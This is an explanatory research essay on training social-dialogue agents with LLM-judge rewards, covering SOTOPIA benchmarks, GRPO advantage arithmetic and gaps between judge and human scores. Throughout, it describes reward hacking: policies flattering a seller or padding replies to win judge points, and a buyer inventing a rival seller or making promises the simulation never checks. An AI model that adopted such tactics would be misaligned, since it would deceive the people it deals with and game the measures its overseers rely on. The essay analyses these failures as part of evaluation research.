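# Reward hacking and evaluator bias when a language model judges social and goal-directed dialogue

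## How a language model's score becomes a training reward

An LLM judge is a language model that reads a conversation, or one reply within it, and gives it a score. Developers use such judges to test agents that bargain, persuade, console or cooperate, because hiring people to read thousands of conversations is slow and expensive. The score can also serve as a reward, the number that training tries to raise. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, points out that both jobs involve taking generated text and producing a measure of its quality. A wrong score in a test misleads whoever reads the results, but when the score is used as a reward, the error alters the model being trained.

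### One bargaining episode

*SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) introduces an environment in which two characters pursue private goals through conversation. In one scenario, a seller is asking $100 for an antique chair. The buyer's instructions set a goal of $80 and the seller's a goal of $90, so no price satisfies both, and neither side sees the other's figure.

In an invented run of this scenario, the buyer opens at $70, the seller comes down to $95, the buyer points out a scratch on one leg, and after ten turns they settle at $85. Language models fill every role. The policy, the model being trained, plays the buyer, and a partner model with fixed weights plays the seller. When the conversation ends, the judge receives the transcript and the buyer's goal. Following SOTOPIA's instructions, it restates the goal, analyses how far the buyer achieved it, and gives a whole-number score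 from 0 to 10. A training procedure must then convert that score, say a 6, into a change in the policy's weights.

The chair scenario is one of 90 that Zhou and colleagues combined with 40 invented characters, each with an occupation, a personality and a secret. Strangers see none of each other's profiles, while friends, relatives and lovers see everything except the secrets. On each turn an agent can speak, gesture, act physically, do nothing or leave. The episode ends when someone leaves or after 20 turns, a limit the designers chose because people normally finish most of the tasks by then. The judge then scores each agent on seven dimensions.

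| Dimension | Range | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0 to 10 | How far the agent achieved its private goal |
| Believability | 0 to 10 | Whether it behaved naturally and in character |
| Knowledge | 0 to 10 | Whether it gained new and important information |
| Relationship | −5 to 5 | Whether the tie to the other character improved or suffered |
| Financial and material benefits | −5 to 5 | What it gained or lost in money, goods or prospects |
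| Secret | −10 to 0 | Whether it gave away what it wanted to hide |
| Social rules | −10 to 0 | Whether it broke norms or laws |

The scores for secrets and social rules cannot rise above zero because the designers treat keeping secrets and following social rules as a baseline that earns no credit. The overall score is the average of the seven scores, so a flawless agent would reach only 40/7, or about 5.7. An overall score between 3 and 4 is therefore better than it looks beside a goal completion score of 8.

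### When a goal has a checkable answer

The buyer wanted the chair for $80 but agreed to pay $85. Anyone could check this against the transcript, as could a few lines of code. The code could also give partial credit, since the buyer wanted $20 off and got $15, or three quarters of the discount. A judge has more latitude. SOTOPIA's guidelines for human annotators call for a positive rating when an agent made efforts towards its goal or achieved it only remotely, and the 0 to 10 scale doesn't specify how many points a price of $85 is worth. Even so, the agreed price provides an outside check on the judge's score.

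In another invented scenario, one friend's goal is to make peace after missing the other's wedding. The other friend eventually replies that it's fine, really. Some readers will take this as forgiveness, and others as a polite way of closing the subject. Between real people, whether the friend called in the following months would help to settle the question. A simulated friendship ends with the conversation, so someone has to judge from the transcript alone whether the goal was reached.

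Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025) argue in *SOTOPIA-RL* that social training needs its own reward design because a social exchange must be judged on several dimensions at once, whereas a maths answer or a program usually has a clear test of success. They add that single utterances relate only loosely to the result. For example, a misleading claim can secure a better deal, while a correct answer in mathematics usually requires correct steps.

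### Filtering, reward models and live judging

The simplest way to use a score like the 6 in training is as a filter. A developer runs many conversations, has the judge score them all, keeps the high scorers and fine-tunes the policy to reproduce the successful agent's turns. *SOTOPIA-π* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) trained a policy this way on GPT-4's scores for goal completion, the dimension on which GPT-4 agreed best with human raters. A fixed cut-off worked poorly across tasks of unequal difficulty, so the study kept a top-scoring proportion of conversations instead. The reason may be that in tasks like the chair sale, the buyer and seller cannot both succeed, so a high cut-off would tend to discard haggling and fill the training set with easy, friendly scenarios. Filtering also discards most of the information in the score, because a 10 counts no more than an 8 among the dialogues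 kept, and the policy learns nothing from the failures.

A second model can be trained to score individual utterances, using labels derived from the judge's episode scores. Yu and colleagues had GPT-4o read finished dialogues and estimate how much each utterance contributed to the result, as a fraction between 0 and 1. They multiplied that fraction by the episode's score to label the utterance. If the chair episode earned a 6, an opening bid with full credit gets 6 and a question about the chair's age with half credit gets 3. They computed separate labels for goal completion, relationship and knowledge, rescaled each to run from 0 to 1 and averaged the three. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter language model as the reward model, minimising the squared error in its prediction of the averaged label from only the conversation up to that utterance.

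The labels use hindsight because an early move can determine the final result. Zhou and colleagues observed that GPT-4, when buying a phone with a target price of $454, sometimes opened at exactly $454, so every later concession pushed the price above the target. A human buyer in the same scenario opened at $400. GPT-4's opening bid doesn't exceed the target, so a scorer that sees only the conversation so far can mark the bid down only if it has learned that such openings end badly.

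In reinforcement learning, the trained reward model scores each reply the policy writes, and an update makes high-scoring replies more likely. In Yu and colleagues' set-up, the reward model scores the reply before the partner model has answered, so the score is a prediction of how useful the reply will be. Because the reward model learned from a judge, the score can reflect the judge's errors as well as the reward model's own. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which trained a policy to solve mathematics problems, notes that an old reward model may no longer suffice once the policy has changed, and tested a remedy in which the reward model keeps training on the policy's newer outputs.

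The most direct method is to call the judge itself, rather than the copy, on every sampled reply or finished dialogue during reinforcement learning. The obstacle is the high cost of LLM ratings, which Wang and colleagues named as the problem that online training would have to solve. Yu and colleagues trained for about 3,000 steps with 16 sampled replies per prompt, so scoring every reply with a judge would have taken 48,000 calls even with only one prompt per step.

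### Eight replies, one update

Yu and colleagues trained their policy with GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, which *DeepSeekMath* introduced. An older method, PPO, trains an additional model, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO does without it. The policy answers the same prompt several times, and the group's average reward serves as the expectation. For reply *i* with reward rᵢ, in a group with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the advantage is

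Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

Training makes replies with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. To keep the policy from changing too abruptly, it caps how much a single update can gain by changing a reply's probability, and it penalizes the policy for moving away from a reference copy.

Suppose the seller has just lowered the price to $95, and the policy samples eight replies for the buyer. The replies and rewards below are invented.

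| Buyer's reply | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts $95 | 2 | −3 | −1.5 |
| Offers $92 | 4 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Repeats $70 without a reason | 4 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Asks how old the chair is | 4 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Offers $80 without a reason | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Offers $85 in cash | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Offers $80, citing the scratch | 7 | +2 | +1.0 |
| Offers $80, citing the scratch, with three sentences praising the seller's taste | 9 | +4 | +2.0 |

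The mean is 5. The squared differences from the mean add up to 32, and dividing by eight gives a variance of 4, so the standard deviation is 2. In *DeepSeekMath*, every token in a reply receives that reply's advantage. In the last row, the offer, the scratch and the flattery all get +2.0, although the offer and the scratch got only +1.0 without the flattery.

If the judge scored all eight replies one point higher, the mean would also rise by one and no advantage would change. But dividing by σ can magnify small differences between scores. Suppose a reward model gives four replies 7.0 and four slightly longer ones 7.2. The standard deviation is 0.1, so the advantages are −1 and +1, as large as those that separated a reasoned offer from an unreasoned one in the table. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a bias of the method, which favours questions whose answers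 vary little in correctness. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division, which reduces the advantages in this example to −0.1 and +0.1.

A script could instead compute the reward, giving 1 if the buyer pays $80 or less and 0 otherwise. If two of eight attempts succeed, the successes get an advantage of +1.73 and the failures −0.58. If none succeeds, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that with such pass-or-fail rewards σ sets the strength of the GRPO update, which is greatest when half the attempts succeed and zero when all attempts get the same reward. By their formula, if a buyer succeeds one time in ten, all eight attempts in a group will get the same reward about 43 per cent of the time. DAPO, another variant, discards those groups.

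A judge's graded scores seldom tie across all eight replies, so nearly every group yields an update. This is useful, particularly early in training, when successes are rare. But when all eight buyers miss the price, the judge's scores still rank them, whereas the script would score them equally and produce no update. The policy then learns from the judge's ranking, whatever it is based on.

### Bias in the judge, hacking in the policy

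Evaluator bias is a systematic error in a judge's scores, such as extra credit for length or warmth. The last two rows of the table show an example, assuming that praising the seller's taste did not help the negotiation. If the judge had given both replies a 7, each would have had an advantage of about 1.44. The two extra points for flattery raised the flattering reply's advantage to 2.0 and lowered the plain reply's to 1.0.

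Reward hacking occurs when a policy learns to raise its reward in ways that do not serve, or that harm, what the reward was meant to measure. Gehrmann describes the trained model as optimising for spurious correlations in the reward model and failing to learn the intended behaviour. He traces the problem to systems that were rewarded for sharing words with a reference text and produced clumsy prose full of matching words. He also connects it with Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

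A developer can find a bias before training by scoring the same offers with and without the praise. The bias may be harmless until training starts. If the policy flatters in one reply out of a thousand, the extra points barely change its average score, and a test of the untrained policy will show no problem. During reinforcement learning, however, ten thousand prompts with eight replies each contain about 80 flattering replies at the starting rate, and each one that outscores its group makes further flattery more likely. Filtering also favors flattery, but a single round can only choose among existing dialogues.

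Reward hacking can also occur without evaluator bias. Suppose the buyer invents a rival seller with an identical chair at $75 and gets the price down to $80. A judge that scores goal completion at 10 is correct, because the buyer did reach the goal. But if the developer wanted an honest negotiator, the policy has still hacked the reward. A more accurate judge would not help, because the fault lies in rewarding only one of the seven dimensions.

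Yu and colleagues use a more practical criterion, counting a gain as reward hacking when it holds only with one partner model or one judge, or fails to carry over to people. A gain from reward hacking can still hold across several judges, because judges that share a bias toward long replies would all give high scores to a policy that had learned to pad.

### Correlation, kappa and the judge-human gap

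Whether a judge is fit to supply rewards depends partly on how its scores compare with people's. Researchers measure this in different ways, which can give very different impressions of the same judge. Here are five invented dialogues with goal completion scores from a judge and from people.

| | A | B | C | D | E | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human score | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 5.0 |
| Judge score | 6 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 9 | 7.4 |

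Pearson correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight-line relationship. Here it is 0.94, which would be a good result in most papers. The judge-human gap is the judge's mean score minus the human mean for the same conversations, and here it is 2.4 points on a ten-point scale. The correlation doesn't reflect this gap, because adding a constant to every judge score leaves the correlation unchanged.

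Cohen's kappa measures how well two raters agree when sorting cases into categories, corrected for the agreement expected by chance. If pₒ is the share of cases on which they agree and pₑ is the share expected by chance from how often each rater uses each category, kappa is (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ). A value of 1 means full agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If a score of 6 or more counts as success, the judge passes all five dialogues and the humans pass two, so they agree on two out of five. A judge that passes everything would agree with these humans 40 per cent of the time by chance, so kappa is (0.4 − 0.4) / 0.6 = 0, even though the same ten scores have a correlation of 0.94.

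Versions of kappa differ in how they calculate chance agreement. Zhou and colleagues report Randolph's kappa for their human annotators. This version assumes that every category is equally likely, and it would be −0.2 on the five dialogues.

Real evaluations show the same combination. For the policy that Yu and colleagues trained, GPT-4o's goal scores correlated with human scores at 0.866, but their mean was 1.92 points higher (7.81 versus 5.89). A steady gap would cancel out of a GRPO update, but it would still mislead anyone who compared the judge's mean with a human one, and it would let weak dialogues pass a filter with a fixed score threshold. A gap that widens during training, as Wang and colleagues found, is more troubling because the policy's own changes must then be contributing to it.

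A judge's correlation with human scores is also limited as evidence about its rewards. Researchers usually compute correlation across dialogues from many scenarios, whereas GRPO compares replies to a single prompt. A judge may correlate highly with people just by scoring hard scenarios low and easy ones high, as they do, yet still rank eight replies to the same seller in the wrong order.

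## The case for training on a judge's score

The argument for using a judge's score as a reward starts from the lack of alternatives. No rule can compute whether one friend has forgiven another, and people rate too slowly for reinforcement learning, which needs each batch of scores before the next update. Yu and colleagues' policy wrote at least 48,000 replies in a training run of about 24 hours. At one minute per reply, a person would need at least 800 hours to rate them.

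Supporters of this view accept that judges make mistakes, but claim that the scores are good enough to learn from if the judge sees the whole conversation and answers narrow questions about it. Yu and colleagues argue that separate questions about the goal, the relationship and the information gained are easier to answer reliably than one question about overall quality. They also treat the scores for single utterances as an intermediate step. On this view, those scores need not match human scores one by one, and the most important evidence is whether both language models and people find the trained policy better.

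### From an episode's score to an utterance's reward

For *SOTOPIA-RL*, GPT-4o labelled dialogues it had held with itself. It rated how important each of an agent's utterances was to the result, separately for each dimension, from 0 (no effect) to 3 (a significant effect). GPT-4o was instructed to judge how critical an utterance was regardless of its quality, and to take the other agent's response into account. Once an agent had reached its goal, its later utterances were supposed to get no more than 1.

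On each dimension, the label for an utterance is

r_t = G × A(a_t, τ)

Here G is the episode's score on that dimension, a_t is the utterance at turn t, τ is the whole episode, and A is the importance rating converted to a scale from 0 to 1. The method rescales each dimension's labels with (r_t − min) / (max − min) before averaging the three dimensions.

The buyer offered $80 for the chair and pointed out the scratch. Suppose the seller replied that nobody else had asked about the chair, which was useful for the buyer to know. The scores below are invented, and dividing importance by three to get credit is an assumption.

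| | Goal | Relationship | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episode score, G | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Importance of the offer, 0 to 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Credit, A | 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Label, G × A | 6 | 0.67 | 2 |
| Lowest and highest label in the data | 0 and 10 | −5 and 5 | 0 and 10 |
| Rescaled label | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.20 |

The average, 0.46, is the number that the reward model learns to predict for this offer.

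The published formula doesn't specify which utterances supply the minimum and maximum. If they come from the whole dataset, as in the table, an equally important offer in an episode that scored 3 for its goal would get a rescaled goal label of 0.30, half as much. If they come from a single episode, G cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator. The most important utterance would then get a goal label of 1 whether the episode scored 9 or 2, and multiplying by G would not serve its stated purpose of giving more weight to utterances from successful conversations.

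Yu and colleagues first fine-tuned their 7-billion-parameter policy to imitate GPT-4o's dialogues (behaviour cloning). They then used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, to train it on single replies, so only the reward model could account for how a reply would affect later turns.

### How credit and dimensions change the score

Yu and colleagues replaced parts of the design one at a time to find out which ones matter. They tested each version on SOTOPIA-hard, a set of 14 difficult scenarios from the original 90, with the imitating policy as the partner and GPT-4o as the judge.

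| Reward used in training | Goal completion score |
|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 6.76 |
| Goal: full episode score for every utterance | 5.61 |
| Goal: full episode score for one key utterance, 0 for the rest | 6.64 |
| Goal: episode score split into shares | 6.74 |
| Goal: direct credit, as in the formula | 7.21 |
| Goal, relationship and knowledge: direct credit | 7.81 |
| The same three, with labels given during the conversation | 6.69 |

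Every reward in the table depends on GPT-4o's judgement, but only direct credit with hindsight improved on imitation. Giving each utterance the full episode score made the policy more than a point worse, probably because a blunder in a successful conversation earned as much as the offer that closed the deal. The last row supports letting the judge see the ending, because the policy scored slightly below imitation alone when GPT-4o labelled each utterance without knowing what followed.

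People roughly agreed with GPT-4o's hindsight labels. Four annotators labelled the utterances in 20 dialogues. Correlations between their labels and GPT-4o's ranged from 0.64 to 0.77, while correlations between annotators ranged from 0.72 to 0.93. GPT-4o therefore agreed with the annotators somewhat less than most of them agreed with one another, but its labels were not arbitrary. Labels from weaker models also correlated with GPT-4o's at above 0.7, so the method may not need the best available judge.

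The improvement from adding dimensions is harder to interpret. Doubling the weight on goal completion lowered the goal score from 7.81 with equal weights to 7.05, below the 7.21 from training on the goal alone. Doubling the weight on knowledge gave 7.41, and doubling the weight on relationship gave 7.27. Adding believability as a fourth dimension gave 6.30. The paper's main text describes the choice of weights as having little impact, but its appendix describes any change from equal weights as harmful. Some of the best version's lead may be luck, because similar designs scored so differently and were compared on the same 14 scenarios that supply the headline result.

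Another experiment used the reward models without reinforcement learning. The imitating policy wrote several candidate replies at each turn, and a reward model picked one. The three-dimension reward model raised the goal score only from 6.76 to 6.85, while the one trained on split shares raised it to 7.20. In reinforcement learning the order was reversed, with 7.81 for the three-dimension model and 6.74 for split shares. A reward model's skill at choosing among the starting policy's replies was thus a poor guide to how much the policy would improve when trained with it. This may be because reinforcement learning moved the policy towards replies it had rarely written before, and the earlier test barely measured the reward model's accuracy on those.

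These experiments show that the design raises the scores GPT-4o gives. Because GPT-4o supplied both the labels and the test scores, they cannot show whether the conversations are better or GPT-4o overrates them.

### Five partners and five judges

Yu and colleagues argue that their gains are genuine because they persist when the partner or the judge changes. The table shows how much the full method improves on the imitating policy's goal completion score on SOTOPIA-hard. GPT-4o is the judge throughout the partner column, and the imitating policy is the partner throughout the judge column.

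| Model | Gain with this model as partner | Gain with this model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating policy | +0.99 | not tested |
| GPT-4o | +1.48 | +1.05 |
| GPT-4 | not tested | +1.49 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +0.17 | +1.29 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +0.38 | +0.92 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | +0.76 | +0.86 |

The judge column is the paper's best evidence against a narrow form of reward hacking. Four of the five judges played no part in the reward, and the gain was at least 0.86 with each of them. The policy cannot have succeeded only by learning a quirk of GPT-4o's, but all five judges may share a preference, for instance for longer replies. Over the same training, the average utterance grew from 37 to 77 words and the average conversation from 14.4 to 19.6 turns, close to SOTOPIA's limit of 20. Yu and colleagues present the added length as richer engagement and as evidence that the policy did not collapse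 into curt, formulaic replies.

The results by partner are less reassuring. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the partner, the goal score rose by only 0.17, and the average over all seven dimensions fell from 3.35 to 3.24. With either DeepSeek-V3 or Qwen2.5-72B as the partner, a policy trained on goal completion alone did worse than one trained by imitation.

Another group, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), has since retrained the method to compare it with their own in *SocialRL*, using the same hard scenarios but different partners and a different judge. The retrained policy beat imitation by 1.75 points with Qwen2.5-7B as the partner and by 0.74 with Qwen3-8B. It was 0.06 behind with Qwen3.5-35B and 0.77 behind with GPT-5.5, the most capable of the four partners. Researchers seldom tune a rival method as carefully as their own, and repeated evaluations of these policies had standard deviations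 of roughly 0.3 to 0.5. Still, the pattern fits the small gain against Claude, and the method's advantage has been more consistent across judges than across partners.

Yu and colleagues also point out that, with GPT-4o as the partner, their policy outscored GPT-4o itself by 7.17 to 6.97, whereas copying GPT-4o could at best have matched it. The policy evidently learned something beyond imitation, but it is less clear what. Unlike GPT-4o, it was trained on this reward, so it could have scored higher by negotiating better, by learning what GPT-4o scores highly as the judge, or both.

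Yu and colleagues also checked for wider damage. Given ordinary instructions, the trained policy was less likely than the imitation policy to continue a text with toxic language (0.50 against 0.78), and it did equally well on questions of common-sense morality. These tests would not detect a policy that misleads its partner politely. They list manipulation and deception among the risks that current tests may not fully capture.

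### What the human ratings can show

The most direct test is whether people also find the trained policy better. Four annotators from the research team first agreed on scores for five practice dialogues. They then rated goal completion in 28 conversations per training method, two from each hard scenario. Two annotators rated each conversation without knowing which method had produced which speaker.

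| Method | Judge's mean | Human mean | Difference | Judge-human correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOTOPIA-π (imitation and filtering) | 6.84 | 5.41 | 1.43 | 0.674 |
| Reinforcement learning, goal only | 7.21 | 5.80 | 1.41 | 0.754 |
| Reinforcement learning, three dimensions | 7.81 | 5.89 | 1.92 | 0.866 |

People ranked the three methods in the same order as GPT-4o did. The step from SOTOPIA-π to goal-only training is the best evidence here for judge rewards, because it raised the judge's mean score by 0.37 and the human mean by 0.39. Adding the relationship and knowledge rewards raised the judge's mean by another 0.60 but the human mean by only 0.09. Over both steps, the human mean rose about half as much as the judge's.

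The 0.09 difference is very uncertain because it comes from so few conversations. The paper doesn't report the spread of the human scores, but if individual conversations varied with a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two means, each from 28 conversations, would have a standard error of about 0.53. The 95 per cent interval would run from roughly −1.0 to 1.1, which includes both zero and the judge's 0.60. Comparing the same scenarios across methods could narrow the interval somewhat. The ratings therefore provide very little support for the claim that the extra dimensions help, though they don't refute it.

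The judge's means match the scores from the full SOTOPIA-hard evaluation to the second decimal. That evaluation paired 10 sets of characters with each of the 14 scenarios, so the judge's mean probably covers about 140 conversations and the human mean 28. If so, part of the 1.92-point difference could come from which conversations the annotators happened to receive, and the difference is only an estimate of the judge-human gap.

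The rise in correlation from 0.754 to 0.866 suggests that GPT-4o ranked the final policy's conversations more as people did. This doesn't settle the matter in the judge's favour, because a judge could add the same undeserved bonus to every conversation by the new policy without lowering the correlation. Correlation also tends to rise when conversations differ more in quality, because clear successes and failures are easier to rank. The rise may also be chance, since at this sample size the 95 per cent interval around 0.754 runs from about 0.53 to 0.88.

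The annotators also rated the imitating policy, but the results table omits its human score, so readers cannot tell how much of the 1.05-point gain over imitation would appear in human ratings. Because the reported human scores cover only goal completion, it is also unclear whether people would have noticed any improvement in relationships, which was one purpose of the added rewards.

### Real skill or a halo effect

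Training also raised some scores that it did not directly reward. On SOTOPIA-hard, the score for financial and material benefits rose from 0.56 to 1.16 under the three-dimension reward. A policy trained only on relationship scored 7.24 on goal completion, slightly higher than the 7.21 scored by the policy trained on goal completion itself. Yu and colleagues conclude that the dimensions are correlated, and suggest that relationship and knowledge help keep a conversation moving towards the goal.

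A halo effect, in which a rater's good impression in one respect raises the scores in others, could produce the same numbers. A friendlier buyer may win a lower price, or may only make the judge feel that the negotiation went well. The experiments did not separate these explanations, so both are inferences. In the bargaining scenarios, a script could test them by comparing agreed prices before and after training. If prices improved in line with the goal scores, the model would have become better at bargaining.

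The scores on the other dimensions are evidence against a simple halo effect. Believability stayed at 9.01 and social rules at −0.06, while the score for keeping secrets fell from 0.00 to −0.26, and from −0.09 to −0.61 across all 90 scenarios. A general bias toward the policy would be unlikely to lower its score for keeping secrets. The drop also shows a downside of the reward, which gave credit for progress, warmth and information but did not penalize disclosure.

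### Judges in training and testing in 2026

Newer methods rely on judges at least as heavily. In *One Model, All Roles*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) had a single model play every participant in a conversation. When the conversation ended, GPT-5 scored each participant on SOTOPIA's seven dimensions, and the combined score became the reward. GPT-5-Chat, from the same family, did all the evaluation, using 100 conversations between the trained model and the original.

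The trained model improved moderately on the dimensions in the reward and more on skills the reward left out, such as empathy and seeking compromise. Jiang and colleagues take this as evidence that social intelligence can emerge without human supervision. A halo effect could explain some of the improvement in those skills, because GPT-5-Chat also scored them. One tactic the paper highlights is proposing fried chicken tonight and promising a salad bar tomorrow. Between people this can be a fair compromise, but the simulation ends before tomorrow, so the model can be rewarded without keeping the promise.

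Jiang and colleagues report that such training easily fails through severe reward hacking unless they begin with fine-tuning on good conversations, have GPT-5 screen every turn, and stop early when too many turns fail the screen or the policy becomes unstable. With one score for a whole conversation, a poor turn can earn credit because the conversation ended well, as it could when every utterance received the full score in *SOTOPIA-RL*. The same problem arose in Werewolf, a game in which one team hides its identity from the other. The reward there came from winning, which can be determined without a judge, but one side always wins however badly everyone plays. The GPT-5 screen, which removed the reward from turns that repeated the instructions or mixed languages, is therefore a point in favour of judges, because something still had to assess the individual turns even when the result was checkable.

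In *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding*, Wang, Chong and colleagues (2026) have the policy write a strategy before each reply. A language model scores progress towards the goal from 0 to 10 before and after the reply, and the reward depends on how much of the remaining distance the reply covers. Moving from 4 to 7 covers half of the remaining six points, and moving from 8 to 9 covers half of the remaining two, so both earn 0.75, while no change earns 0.5. They then multiply the result by a factor, computed from overlapping word pairs, that lowers the reward when the policy repeats its previous reply.

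This method also addresses a known weakness of judges. Their scores can vary even for nearly identical dialogues, and GRPO can magnify small differences. When the goal scores for a group of sampled replies vary too little, the method instead rewards each reply for following the strategy, as rated by another language model. Wang, Chong and colleagues report a 7.32 per cent improvement over GPT-4o in goal completion on SOTOPIA. Switching rewards in this way should reduce the effect of random variation in the scores. It offers less protection against a consistent bias, such as one towards longer replies, because such a bias widens the spread of scores and can push it over the threshold.

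In *SocialRL*, a reward model from the Qwen family writes two to four pass-or-fail criteria for each of six dimensions at every turn, and the pass rates become the turn's reward. There is also a reward for the overall outcome at the end. The prompt for judging goal completion requires a passage in which the other person clearly agrees, so polite vagueness does not count. Against GPT-5.5, the full reward raised the success rate from 52.5 to 63.3 per cent on a set of test scenarios derived from SOTOPIA-π. Without the turn-level rewards, the rate reached only 53.2 per cent, consistent with *SOTOPIA-RL*'s finding that credit for individual utterances matters.

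Three annotators checked the judge's scores on 100 dialogues. The scores correlated with their ratings at 0.816 for single turns, 0.930 for goal completion and 0.946 for changes in the relationship. This is strong support for the judge, but the audit did not test whether people found the trained policy better than the untrained one. The paper names only one judge model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so the same model appears to have provided the outcome reward and graded the final test.

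Even by that judge's scores, the improvement was uneven. Wang, Wang and colleagues trained four policies and report an average gain of 9.2 percentage points across four benchmarks. On SOTOPIA-hard with GPT-5.5 as the partner, two of the four scored lower on reaching their goals after training. Qwen3-8B fell from 6.58 to 5.94, and Gemma-3-4B from 7.05 to 6.22.

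## The case that training inflates the judge's score

A judge can be accurate enough to compare existing models and become unreliable once a model has trained on its scores. This is consistent with GPT-4's goal scores agreeing fairly well with human ones in the original SOTOPIA tests, because nobody had selected those conversations for their scores. Training favours whatever scores highly, including both good conversations and mediocre ones that the judge overrates. A test of the judge before training is therefore weak evidence of how accurately it will rate the trained model.

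In *SOTOPIA-π* (2024), Wang and colleagues trained a policy on GPT-4's scores and found that GPT-4 overestimated agents trained specifically for social interaction. They called for evaluators that stay accurate on models fine-tuned with them.

### The gap before and after training

Training started from Mistral-7B, a small open model, and GPT-4 wrote 100 new social tasks for each round. Ten pairs of characters acted out each task. In behaviour cloning, GPT-4 played both characters and Mistral learned to reproduce its turns. In self-reinforcement, Mistral played both and learned from its own dialogues. Both methods filtered the dialogues by GPT-4's goal scores. Behaviour cloning kept the two highest-scoring performances of each role in every task, plus lower-ranked ones that cleared a threshold based on average scores. Self-reinforcement kept the top 20 per cent in each task. The best policy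 was trained with behaviour cloning, then self-reinforcement.

Each policy then talked to GPT-3.5 in SOTOPIA's 14 hard scenarios. GPT-4 and human annotators rated the same 28 dialogues per policy, two from each scenario. Two annotators rated each dialogue without knowing which character the policy had played. When they strongly disagreed, for example by more than five points on goal completion, the researchers discarded their ratings and collected new ones, as happened with about a fifth of the data.

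| Model | GPT-4's mean | Human mean | Judge-human gap | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B before training | 3.25 | 2.89 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| Self-reinforcement only | 3.96 | 3.32 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| Behaviour cloning only | 4.82 | 3.55 | 1.27 | 0.73 |
| Behaviour cloning, then self-reinforcement | 5.71 | 4.29 | 1.42 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4 | 5.89 | 5.25 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4.21 | 4.08 | 0.13 | not reported |

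After training, a 7-billion-parameter model scored almost as high as GPT-4 when GPT-4 was the judge, but about a point lower than GPT-4 when people were. Training raised the model's mean score by 2.46 points in GPT-4's ratings and by 1.40 points in human ratings, so people saw a little over half of the apparent gain.

The correlation also fell, from 0.76 to 0.58, which suggests that GPT-4 was worse at telling the best policy's good dialogues from its bad ones. With 28 dialogues, the drop could easily be chance. In the later *SOTOPIA-RL* experiments, the correlation was instead highest for the most heavily rewarded policy.

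### Does GPT-4 simply favour its own style?

The gap for GPT-4's own agent was 0.64, less than half the gap for the best trained policy. Behaviour cloning taught Mistral to write like GPT-4, so GPT-4 may have scored it higher for its familiar style. But if that were the only cause, GPT-4's own agent should have had the largest gap.

This is evidence against a fixed bonus for GPT-4's style, but imitation may still have contributed. Behaviour cloning accounts for 0.91 of the 1.06-point widening, and the self-reinforcement that followed added only 0.15. A small model may pick up GPT-4's courteous, cooperative phrasing more easily than its bargaining skill. A judge that rewards the phrasing would then overrate the small model more than GPT-4. Training another policy on unfiltered GPT-4 dialogues would have separated the effect of imitation from that of selecting on scores, but Wang and colleagues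 didn't include one. Their policy with self-reinforcement alone comes closest to separating them, because it never trained on GPT-4's dialogues. Its gap grew by 0.28, which is too little to interpret with so few dialogues.

The other six dimensions are a better check because the filter used only goal scores. The table shows the gap between the judge's scores and human scores on the same 28 dialogues per model. It leaves out the secrets dimension, where almost all the scores were zero.

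| Dimension | Gap before training | Gap for the best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0.36 | 1.42 |
| Knowledge | 1.52 | 2.34 |
| Financial and material benefits | −0.27 | 0.18 |
| Relationship | 0.35 | −0.20 |
| Social rules | 1.11 | 0.28 |
| Believability | 3.00 | 1.91 |
| Average of all seven | 0.84 | 0.85 |

Three of these gaps shrank, the average did not change, and the largest increase was on the one dimension that the filter selected for. This fits the inflation view well. If GPT-4 had started overrating the trained policy in general, most of the gaps should have grown. The gap on knowledge also grew, and imitation is a plausible cause, because GPT-4's own agent had a gap of 2.44 on that dimension.

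### How large the inflation really was

Small samples make the size of the effect uncertain. The 1.40-point gain in human scores has a p-value of 0.059, which implies a 95 per cent interval from about −0.1 to 2.9. If the judge's scores vary as much as the human ones, the interval for the 1.06-point widening is roughly 0 to 2.1.

GPT-4 rated 140 dialogues per model from the same scenarios, and on that larger set its mean score rose by only 1.50, from 3.84 to 5.34. The 28 dialogues that people rated were therefore ones in which GPT-4 gave the untrained model unusually low scores and the best policy unusually high ones. Some of this must reflect real differences between dialogues, which people would have noticed too. The rest is random error in GPT-4's scores, which exaggerates how much the gap between judge and human scores widened. A rough correction, using the published correlations and assuming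 that judge and human scores are equally spread, reduces the widening from 1.06 to about 0.8, which is still more than twice the gap before training.

### Newer judges

The judge in these experiments was a version of GPT-4 from June 2023, and a current model might do better. To find out, someone would have to collect human ratings before and after training on the newer judge's scores. As of October 2026 nobody appears to have done this for social goals.

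*SOTOPIA-RL* comes closest to testing whether training widens the gap between the judge's scores and human scores, but Yu and colleagues give no human mean for their starting policy, so nobody can tell whether it did. *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* (2025) reports that Claude 4.0 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B, like GPT-4o, ranked its new training method above ordinary GRPO. The paper adds that nobody had validated those two judges against human annotations in SOTOPIA, so all three judges could be overrating the same thing.

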